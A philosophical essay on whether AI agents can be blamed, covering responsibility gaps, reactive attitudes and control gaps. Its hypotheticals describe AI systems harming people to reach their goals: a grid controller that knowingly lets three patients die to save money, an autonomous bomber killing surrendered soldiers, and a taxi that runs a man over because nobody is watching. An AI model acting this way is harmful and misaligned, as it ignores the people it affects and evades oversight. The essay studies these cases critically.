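# Can artificial agents be blamed or morally criticised?

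## What is blame, and what would make a machine a fitting target of it?

Blame is a critical response to an agent for a wrong, or for the ill will or indifference it showed. It goes beyond judging that the agent caused harm. Philosophers have mostly studied blame between humans, and have argued about what a person must be like to deserve it. The same question arises for artificial agents, which are machines that represent their surroundings and choose actions to achieve their goals. When such a machine harms people, it may itself deserve blame, or every criticism of it may really be a criticism of the people who made and deployed it.

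In a hypothetical case, a machine runs a city's power supply, and its operators have told it to minimise cost. It cuts the supply to a clinic, which saves $40,000. It has correctly predicted a 90% chance that three patients will die, and they do. The prediction doesn't affect its decision, because it gives their deaths no weight.

Very little concern would have been enough to save them. If the remaining 10% is the chance that nobody dies, the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A machine that counted each death as a cost of w dollars would cut the power only if 40,000 were greater than 2.7w, that is, if w were below about $14,800. For the grid machine, w is zero. Its forecast was accurate and its planning was sound, so neither ignorance nor poor planning explains the deaths.

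The case has two versions. In the first, careless makers made cutting costs the machine's only goal and never checked what it would do when saving money put lives at risk. In the second, careful makers trained it to save money within the limits of safety and tested it thoroughly, but the training still left it with cutting costs as its only goal, which nobody intended and no test revealed. The machine does the same thing for the same reason in both versions, but only the careless makers are plainly at fault.

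### Agency, intelligence and indifference

People often talk about simple devices as if they had minds. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the examples of a vending machine that takes a long time to "think" and a car that "didn't want" to start. Bostrom, a philosopher, suggests that a system may count as having motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. A goal that appears only in the manual would fail that test. The grid machine's goal passes because the machine models the city's demand, compares switching plans by cost and carries out the cheapest. A circuit breaker that trips under overload can also cut off a clinic, but it doesn't compare options or pursue a goal.

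Agency in this thin sense is much less than moral agency, which makes something a candidate for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination among the capacities a candidate for blame must have, and notes that the full list is controversial. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the relevant capacities, and a sceptical camp, which holds that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons.

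If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could be intelligent enough to foresee the deaths without caring about them. As Bostrom states it, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and a search for effective plans can serve any goal. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. Bostrom allows some exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General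 Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

The thesis is about whether an indifferent machine is possible, not how often training will produce one. Still, it means that nobody can dismiss the grid machine as incoherent. A more intelligent version would predict the deaths more precisely but might still have no motive to prevent them. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have a *reason* to prevent them, because they disagree about whether an agent's reasons depend on its existing motives.

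### Four things to say about the machine

After the deaths, people might say any of these things:

- The machine caused the deaths.
- The machine is defective.
- The machine is callous.
- The machine is to blame.

Something without a mind can cause a death. English speakers say that a hurricane is "to blame" for a ruined harbour, or the cat for a broken vase, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of blame nearly always set this causal sense aside. Human beings are not necessarily blameworthy for what they cause, either. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect, and who may well not be blameworthy for it.

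When we call something defective, we grade it against a standard for things of its kind. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called such negative grading "dispraise" and compared it to picking out the worse apples in a shop. A professor who admits in a reference that a student writes badly is dispraising the student but not blaming them. In the two versions of the grid case, only the machine with careful makers is defective, because it does not do what they built it to do. The machine with careless makers meets its specification exactly, and the fault is in the specification.

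"Callous" is a moral criticism. A corroded cable can be defective and cause deaths, but nobody would call it callous, because the word describes how an agent regards other people. Anyone who calls the grid machine callous is treating the zero weight as a morally significant fact about the machine itself.

Blame seems to add something to that description, and philosophers disagree about what. Some identify blame with a judgement about the agent, some with an emotion such as resentment, some with a desire or a change of intentions, and some with whatever performs a certain function, such as protest. Judgement alone seems insufficient, since a criminal can see that a partner's crime was wrong and simply admire the skill of it. Emotion may not be necessary, since George Sher has pointed out that people seem able to blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about him. On any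 of these theories, blame is a response to something objectionable in its target's conduct, attitudes or character, so its target must have conduct or attitudes of the right kind.

### Strawson's account

Much of the modern literature on blame starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963). He observed how much people care about one another's attitudes, beyond the harm or benefit they receive. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will feel a resentment toward the second person that you won't feel toward the first.

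Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. Resentment is a reaction to ill will or indifference from others towards oneself, indignation is its counterpart on behalf of someone else, and guilt is its counterpart for one's own wrongdoing. All of them rest on a demand that people show each other some goodwill, or at least refrain from "active ill will or indifferent disregard". The phrase "indifferent disregard" describes the grid machine's treatment of the patients almost exactly.

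Strawson contrasted these responses with the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, cure or train. This attitude allows fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. It also rules out quarrelling with the person, though not fighting them. Engineers who disconnect the grid machine, study its records and retrain it are taking the objective attitude, and most people would think that sensible.

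Two kinds of plea can defeat resentment. The first kind, such as "He didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative", concerns a particular act. These pleas show that the injury was compatible with proper regard for the victim, without changing the agent's general standing. The second kind concerns the agent. Someone who says "He's only a child" or "his mind has been systematically perverted" is suggesting that others stop demanding regard from him altogether. Gary Watson, an American philosopher, later called the first kind excuses and the second kind exemptions.

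The grid machine has no obvious excuse. Its forecast of the odds was right, nothing forced it to cut the power, and the alternative cost only $40,000. Ignorance would be an excuse if a faulty sensor had reported that the clinic's backup generator was running and the machine would otherwise have kept the power on. That excuse makes sense only for a machine that already gave the patients some weight.

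Exemption is a much harder question. Strawson suspends the demand for regard when an agent is "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", by which he means impervious to guilt, remorse and the feeling of obligation. This seems to exempt the grid machine. But the trait that seems to exempt it is closely related to its disregard for the patients, which seemed to make resentment fitting. A human manager who disregarded the patients once would be a clear target for blame, but a machine that has never had any regard for anyone shows the same disregard more completely, and for that reason starts to seem exempt from blame.

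Strawson argued in the lecture that when people suspend their reactive attitudes, their reason is never that the behaviour was determined in a sense in which all behaviour might be. If he is right, saying that a machine was "only running its program" is not enough to exempt it. Anyone defending the machine would have to say what its program lacks that a human mind has. Strawson also treated exemption as a matter of degree. Young children gradually become fitting targets of the full range of attitudes, and their parents' treatment of them mixes training with something closer to real reproach.

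Strawson's account also gives a reason not to conclude too quickly that machines are fitting targets of blame. He thought that human beings could not give up reactive attitudes towards one another, because a life without them would be one of isolation. This reasoning does not extend to machines, since a city could take a wholly objective attitude to its grid controller without losing any human relationship. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier experiments that people do attribute wrongness and blame to machines. But critics have long objected to reading Strawson as if a community's practice of holding someone responsible were beyond criticism merely because it is the community's practice, and the objection applies equally to blaming machines.

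### Three senses of responsibility

In *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), Watson also distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values. Accountability involves other people, who demand certain conduct and respond adversely when they do not get it. Because that response can burden the agent, accountability raises a question of fairness. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn respect for others, his cruelty may be attributable to him, yet it may be unfair to hold him fully accountable for it.

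David Shoemaker, another American philosopher, added a third sense of responsibility, answerability. *Responsibility From the Margins* (Shoemaker 2015) ties each sense to a capacity and a family of emotions. Attributability concerns having and expressing character traits, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the capacity to govern one's actions by judgements about the worth of reasons, and goes with pride and regret. Accountability concerns the capacity to regard others in judgement and feeling, and goes with gratitude and anger. The theory is also useful for machines because Shoemaker developed it for people who seem responsible in some ways and not in others, including people with psychopathy, dementia or intellectual disabilities.

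The grid machine is most likely to be responsible in the attributability sense. Talbert (2016), reviewing *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that this sense requires a character made up of cares and evaluative commitments, but not the ability to appreciate moral considerations. A person with psychopathy can therefore be a fitting object of disdain for cruelty. Whether the machine qualifies depends largely on whether the zero weight is a settled feature that explains its choices across many situations or a passing fault in one calculation. The case as described suggests a settled feature. A sceptic can reply that an optimisation target is no more a "care" than a thermostat's setting is.

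Answerability is more demanding. On Shoemaker's account, an answerable agent can properly be asked why it did one thing *instead of* another, so it must be able to see the facts that favoured the alternative as reasons. The grid machine could report that the cut saved $40,000. The deaths appear in its model as an outcome but never count against the plan, so it has not judged the saving to be worth more than three lives. Accountability requires the ability to see other people's perspectives as sources of reasons, or to feel what they feel, and the machine as described does neither.

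If Shoemaker is right, the machine could be callous without being accountable. Angela Smith rejects the division between kinds of responsibility that makes this possible, and argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. An agent is responsible for whatever reflects its evaluative judgements, because it makes sense to ask the agent to justify those things. A person's height doesn't reflect their judgements, so it makes no sense to ask them to justify it. For Smith, accountability is answerability for something more serious. A husband who gives his wife the same unwanted flowers every year and a husband who has affairs are responsible in the same way for very different failings.

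Smith argues against treating attributability as a form of responsibility independent of answerability. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person treats others, yet nobody calls a woman cowardly for staying indoors after learning that the disorder keeps her there. Smith concludes that words like "cowardly" presuppose that the person is answerable. By the same reasoning, anyone who decides that the grid machine is not answerable should stop calling it callous and say only that it is dangerous.

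The example is good, but it may not generalise. The disorder shows that what looked like cowardice was something else, but a diagnosis of psychopathy does not show this about apparent cruelty, and many people would still call the behaviour cruel. The grid machine is more like the psychopathy case, since a full account of its workings would confirm that the patients' lives counted for nothing in its decision. That is some reason to think we could still call the machine "callous" even if we could not say it was "to blame". Smith could answer that "callous" would then be only a description, with no moral criticism in it.

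### Apt blame and useful blame

Blame can do good or harm whether or not it fits its target. Public anger at the grid machine might force the city to replace it, even if the machine is not a fitting target. Fitting blame can still do harm, for example by drawing attention away from careless makers.

Some philosophers have tried to explain responsibility by its usefulness alone. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is simply asking where to apply a motive so that punishment and reward achieve their goal. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. Oddly, these theories seem to make the grid machine responsible if a penalty during retraining would change what it does next, since it would then be a suitable place to apply the motive. Yet *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also appeals to usefulness. It assumes that accountability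 exists to maintain or improve society, and concludes that only humans should be held as moral agents. The two conclusions conflict because they rest on different estimates of what blaming or penalising a machine would achieve.

Neither estimate shows whether blame would be apt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace objects to Smart that blame is directed at someone for a past wrong, while a policy of useful blame covers anyone it might influence. In exceptional cases, such a policy could even favour treating a person known to be innocent as blameworthy. Strawson likewise held that social benefit is not "even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it, although he accepted that blame does regulate behaviour and that evidence of its failure can be a good reason to change a practice. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson's defence of responsibility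 as partly consequentialist.

Fear represents its object as dangerous, and it is apt when the object really is dangerous. Fear of the grid machine is clearly apt. Resentment represents its object in a more complicated way, and philosophers disagree about the details. For Gideon Rosen, it includes the thoughts that someone showed an objectionable pattern of concern and that they deserve to suffer for it. For Jada Strabbing, it includes the thoughts that someone showed insufficient good will and that they could have done better. In both accounts, the first thought is much easier to defend for the grid machine than the second. A family that resents the machine might be right that it gave their relative's life no weight, but wrong that it deserves to suffer or could have shown more concern.

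## When no human is at fault, is the machine to blame, or no one?

If the engineers who built the grid machine were careless, the patients' families can blame them. But if the engineers were careful and did nothing wrong, perhaps the indifferent machine is to blame, or perhaps no one is. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one is a fitting candidate.

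The argument that machines create such gaps has four premises:

1. The harm calls for blame.
2. It is unfair to blame people for something they could neither predict nor control.
3. The people who made and used the machine could neither predict nor control what it did.
4. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.

If all four are true, the harm calls for blame but there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

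### Where the argument comes from

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual rule that whoever controls a machine is responsible for what it does. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. But sometimes nobody has enough control. For example, a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars has to wait 20 minutes for each signal to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

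Now suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has covered, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the company.

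Programmers once wrote every instruction and could find and correct every error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights, which Matthias said nobody could interpret directly. With reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, the machine may keep learning after its makers release it. It has to make some mistakes to learn, so its makers must allow for them. Matthias concluded that the makers of such machines gradually lose control of them, and he thought society would not give the machines up.

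*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses similar reasoning to argue against autonomous weapons. In its example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has made no targeting error, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, which is close to the grid machine's reason for cutting off the clinic.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the weapon's limitations, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for blaming the commanding officer seems stronger, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But a weapon that selects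 its own targets is not just inaccurate, and Sparrow argues that as its autonomy increases, it eventually becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices. He thinks the machine can't be blamed either, because blame goes with punishment and only something that can suffer can be punished. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

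Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, moved the argument to everyday machines such as self-driving cars. He cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for such wrongdoers more often and fail to find them. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and he thinks it is harder to close than a gap in compensation, which the law can fill by making companies or insurance funds pay regardless of fault. He considers people culpable only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. He adds that large teams build sophisticated robots, so even when the makers deserve some blame, each person's share may be tiny compared with the harm.

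### What the argument assumes about the machine

The argument depends on the premise that the machine is not a fitting target of blame. Without it, the argument shows only that either the machine is to blame or no one is. So responsibility gaps are not evidence that machines are not responsible, because a case counts as a gap only if we have already ruled out the machine.

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher differ in how much they defend this premise. Matthias mostly doesn't discuss it, though he remarks in a footnote that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship between people and machines. Sparrow relies on his claim about suffering. Danaher gives several reasons to doubt that a machine can be blamed, including that a program may be very good at achieving its goals without having anything like beliefs or intentions, and that even a robot with a humanlike mind might not be sensitive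 to moral reasons. These reasons have to be judged separately from the rest of the argument.

The argument can also be run backwards. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe how the philosopher David Copp did this for organisations. If an organisation does something wrong and each of its members has an excuse or a justification, Copp finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and infers that the organisation must be. Someone could reason the same way about the grid machine with careful makers: three people are dead and somebody must be to blame, but no human is at fault, so it must be the machine.

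The weak step in the argument is the claim that somebody must be to blame. Nobody was to blame when the technician lost the Mars vehicle, and people die in landslides without anyone having wronged them. To show that the clinic deaths were a wrong as well as a misfortune, one would first have to show that the machine can do wrong, which is the conclusion the argument was meant to prove.

Defenders of responsibility gaps have a similar problem. If the machine cannot do wrong and the humans did nothing wrong, it is hard to see why blame for the deaths would be fitting at all. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make this one of their main objections. They say some harms from autonomous machines are accidents for which no blame is fitting, and that in other cases philosophers have given up too soon on finding a person to blame.

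One way to avoid the problem is to compare the machine with a human in the same job. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, reports Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which there is a gap when a merely minimal agent does something for which no one is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A human controller who cut off the clinic for the same reason as the grid machine would clearly be to blame. If the city replaces that controller with a carefully built machine, the same decision may leave nobody to blame, and the families lose something by this even if no one has wronged them.

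Königs objects that whether the human would be responsible depends on details the definition leaves open. That is a fair point about the general definition, but we can fill in the details in the grid case. If the human has the same forecast and the same indifference, and nobody is threatening them, the contrast remains.

Danaher has less trouble here because his gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He grants that a strict believer in retribution could deny that there is a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it.

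### Risks that the makers knew about

The premise that makers could neither predict nor control the machine can mean either that they could not predict the particular decision that caused the harm, or that they could not have known that harm of that kind was a serious possibility. Matthias's examples support the first reading, but people are often to blame for harm that they could not predict in detail. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though the driver couldn't have known which child would step into the road.

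Königs illustrates this with an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict with any precision. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, and the vehicle's unpredictability is no defence, because she should have taken it into account. Königs credits several earlier writers with the same point, including Himmelreich, and Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer in joint work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare such cases to drunkenness. Someone who is very drunk may have no control over what they do, but they could have prevented it while sober.

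Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning. But he argued that statistical predictions do not help to settle responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not rule out errors. This seems wrong when the charge is that someone took an unreasonable risk. To judge that charge, we need to know how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been and what precautions were available.

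The makers of the grid machine are therefore to blame. They could not have known which clinic would lose power or when, but they never checked what the machine would do when lives were at stake. Their conduct probably meets even Danaher's standard of gross negligence. If they had been less careless, Danaher could still say they deserve criticism but not retributive punishment, and Königs would say they deserve blame.

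The careful makers also knew that some risk remained, since no test can rule out every fault. Whether they were wrong to accept it depends on the alternatives. Suppose that human controllers' mistakes kill ten people in the city each decade, and that after testing, there is still a 2% chance that the machine has a hidden fault that will kill 50 people over the same period. If the machine is otherwise harmless, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 50 = 1, so switching to it saves nine lives a decade on average. Makers who install it for that reason knowingly take a risk, but they have a good justification, and they don't become blameworthy if they turn out to be unlucky.

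This case does not seem to be a responsibility gap as Königs understands it. He says that in a gap the absence of responsibility must be due to the machine's autonomy, and he challenges defenders of gaps to say what conduct that autonomy excuses. The makers here are innocent because they were careful. A manufacturer who tested an ordinary relay thoroughly and missed a hidden crack would have the same excuse, though a relay has no autonomy. Unlike the relay, the grid machine predicted the deaths and chose a plan that would probably cause them. That difference does not affect the makers' innocence, and it matters to the question of blame only if the machine itself is open to criticism.

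Sparrow gives the machine's autonomy a larger role, holding that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. If so, the careless makers might also escape blame for the deaths if their machine were autonomous enough. But two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as an assassin and the person who hired him are. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also counts against him. He points out that children in combat make decisions their officers do not control, though the children are too young to be responsible for those decisions. Yet an officer who gives a ten-year-old a rifle is still badly at fault. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for arming the child and not for each killing that follows, but even then a human bears plenty of blame.

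Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the usual picture for a different reason. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology, so learning machines need not create a gap in responsibility. People may well be able to adapt their practices in this way, and if they do, the premise to reject may be that machines are not fitting targets of blame. But a practice of blaming machines could be mistaken, so Tigard needs to explain what makes an extension of the practice a good one.

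### Would a gap do any harm?

One worry is that makers and commanders would have less reason to prevent harm if they could escape blame by pointing to their machines. Königs replies that anyone who was careless or malicious cannot use this excuse. Such people may still face blame, a duty to compensate and punishment meant to deter. This seems to give the grid makers the right incentive, because to avoid blame they must test the machine properly.

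Königs also answers Sparrow's argument about war. The usual principles of just conduct in war require armies to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available. An army can follow or break these rules whether or not anyone is to blame for what its weapons do. Sparrow thinks someone must also be responsible, because killing people when nobody is responsible treats them like vermin. Königs replies that there are other ways to show respect, such as building monuments to the dead, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message.

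The answer about monuments is less convincing. Sparrow says grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, including who was responsible and what their reasons were. The families would learn none of this from a monument outside the clinic.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs's position makes no sense. He compares a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved to a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. This objection is mainly about the word "gap". Königs had already said that if a gap is bad by definition, his claim becomes that there are no gaps, only harms for which nobody is responsible.

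Danaher is concerned with what people will do when they want retribution and cannot have it. They may find scapegoats. After the clinic deaths, the public might blame the engineer who signed the final test report, even though the test was good. A manufacturer that does deserve blame might exploit the same desire by designing robots that attract the blame instead. Danaher adds that people may lose trust in a legal system that punishes no one for serious harm, and that opponents of retribution may have a chance to win support for other approaches. These effects can occur whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

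By 2022, Danaher was defending some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) notes that people often face choices in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something to regret. They can pass the decision to someone else, but then that person bears the burden. Passing it to a machine can reduce the psychological and moral burden, but only if we accept some gap in responsibility.

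The clinic case does not qualify, because choosing between three lives and $40,000 is not hard. But suppose a storm leaves enough power for only one of two clinics, each with three patients on life support. A human controller who had to choose might feel guilty for years, and the families at the other clinic might never forgive them. If a carefully built machine chose, nobody would have to live with that guilt or blame. The argument is plausible for cases like this, but it does not excuse a company that calls a choice tragic when it could have bought a second generator.

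### Fixing control instead of assigning blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the debate should focus on control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. They say there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame for it. They see the real danger as a control gap, which exists when a machine's power to cause things exceeds its ability to respond to moral reasons, or at least to behave as if it did. They hold that makers have a duty to narrow such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable.

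The grid machine has a very large control gap because it controls an entire city's electricity and gives no weight to the lives of the people who depend on it. The gap is the same size whether the makers were careless or careful, so the city has the same reason to act either way and doesn't need to wait for an inquiry into fault. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap: turning the artificial agent into a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety and using social control. An engineer could start by requiring human approval before the machine cuts power to any medical building.

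This is good advice about what to do next, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is to blame. For most of their discussion, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks adopt the working hypothesis that machines are minimal agents, which can reason and act but cannot respond to moral considerations. They also say that if a machine were a moral agent, it could be blamed and there would be no gap.

### Taking responsibility without fault

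The families of the dead patients might want something from the careful makers even if they accept that the makers did nothing wrong. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener tries to explain what they might want with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. Kiener argues that he owes the parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part in what happened, explaining what care he took and assuring them that he takes the child's death seriously.

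Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies whenever someone causes or contributes to a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they fully met that obligation. It is broader than answerability as Shoemaker and Smith describe it, which covers only what reflects a person's judgement. Shoemaker says explicitly that the lorry driver is not answerable for the accident.

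By Kiener's test, the careful makers of the grid machine must answer to the families, because they contributed to the deaths and had an obligation to guard against them. Many other people will also meet its conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a car whenever the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a break in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip coincide, and both people must answer for it. So must any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. In practice, though, it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable, and it would be arbitrary to single out a few.

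A volunteer could solve that problem. Kiener (2022) asked whether people could bridge responsibility gaps at will by taking responsibility. On Kiener's later view, the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and by stepping forward gives the victims permission to turn to them in particular. This answers the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. If the head of the grid company volunteered to meet the families and answer their questions, nobody would have singled her out unfairly.

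Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint that it would be unfair to blame a commander for choices nobody could control, since the commander would have agreed to take responsibility for them. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, describes designers as morally entangled with the systems they create, so they ought to take responsibility for harm even when they are not to blame for it.

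These proposals offer the families an explanation, an apology and a person to speak to. But the careful makers were not callous or negligent, so resenting them for callousness would still be a mistake. Kiener asks why anyone would need blame once a good system of answerability was in place, and says that blame can follow if the answers reveal a fault. In the case where the makers were careful, the answers would reveal that the machine gave the patients' lives no weight. A family member who resents that has understood the facts correctly, but none of the people giving the answers would be a fitting target for the resentment.

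### Present AI agents

In 2004, unpredictable learning machines were still new to most people. Anyone who deploys an AI agent in 2026 has had plenty of warning that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, so "we could not have known" is a weaker excuse than it was. An agent may also depend on one company that trained the underlying model, another that turned it into a product and a customer who gave it access to something important. When the agent causes harm, at least one of them will often have taken a risk they shouldn't have, and the most common difficulty may be finding out which one.

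*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and replaces it with two, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. A gap is epistemic when someone is at fault but investigators cannot discover who, for example which company skipped a safety test. An agent that can move money or switch off power but ignores the people it affects is an example of control misalignment. Engineers can work on the first problem by keeping better records and on the second by limiting what agents can do.

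Philosophers still disagree about cases in which everyone took proper care. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of the dispute to an older one about the significance of reactive attitudes such as resentment. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on prior facts about control and understanding will check those facts first and, if they are missing, conclude that resentment of a machine is misplaced. Someone who gives the attitudes a more basic role may be readier to ask directly whether resentment of the machine makes sense. On either approach, the case for blaming the machine has to rest on its own capacities and the way it treated the patients, not on the fact that no human was at fault.

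## What is the best case that a machine can be blameworthy?

Anyone who argues that the grid machine is blameworthy has to identify something in it that deserves blame. Some philosophers consider only what a machine does, while others consider what it wants or whether it can make moral judgements.

### Good and evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent at all, a system must be interactive (it changes its state in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without any stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

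Whether a system meets these conditions depends on which of its features an observer considers. Floridi and Sanders call this choice of features the level of abstraction. For example, the computer scientist Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game, and the operator draws a bead from it at random to select the machine's next move. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made, and after a win the operator adds more. Someone who watches a series of games sees the machine's play change, so at that level it is an agent. But an observer who can also see inside the boxes finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. At that level the machine is not adaptable, and therefore not an agent.

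Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They treat morality as a threshold on things an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. A city might set the threshold at 0.01 expected deaths per switching decision. The grid machine's decision to cut off the clinic caused 2.7 expected deaths, so the machine would be evil under this definition.

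Floridi and Sanders concede that praising or blaming such a machine would be ridiculous. They call it "accountable", but only in the sense that it is a source of good or evil, which is much weaker than accountability in Watson's sense.

Their account of agency would be an awkward basis for blame in any case. After the deaths, engineers might read the machine's records and find that the patients' lives had no bearing on its decision, which should strengthen the case for blame. But the same records might reveal that a fixed rule determined everything the machine did, and then, on their account, it would no longer be an agent at that level of abstraction.

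### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, look at the motives behind an act. They begin with Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so he runs the man over.

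Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is also to maximise profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually helps, but that breaking them can be more efficient when nobody is watching. It detects the man in the lane, infers that running him over is most efficient, and does so. Travis is clearly ruthless, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is literally blameworthy too.

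They mean blameworthy in the attributability sense. This kind of blame combines a negative moral judgement of the agent, such as that it is "ruthless", with disapproval of what it did. It need not include resentment, and it does not imply that the agent deserves punishment. People often blame each other in this way. For example, someone who says that a strike is the lorry drivers' fault because the drivers are greedy is blaming them, even if the speaker isn't angry about the strike.

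The argument relies on a principle from *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. They hold that a person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that it manifests an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or a lack of intrinsic desires for what is right or good. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. A desire for what is right or good need not be a desire to be moral. A desire to relieve suffering or to avoid killing people counts, because there is a moral reason to do those things.

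Tesber pursues only profit on the road, so it plainly has no desire to avoid killing people. But a falling rock lacks that desire too, so Altehenger and colleagues have to show that Tesber is the kind of thing that has desires, and that the missing desire explains what it did.

### How a machine could have desires

According to the most common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, and this tendency does not depend on a more basic one. A critic might say that Tesber's representations are not real beliefs because they play no part in producing speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that, by this standard, infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia would not have desires either.

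Arpaly and Schroeder prefer the reward theory of desire, which is based on learning. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If her smile is at least partly unexpected, it makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. He is then more likely to respond the same way next time. On this theory, for Louis to want people to smile at him is for his brain to respond to smiles in this way, and to desire anything intrinsically is to have a reward system in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely.

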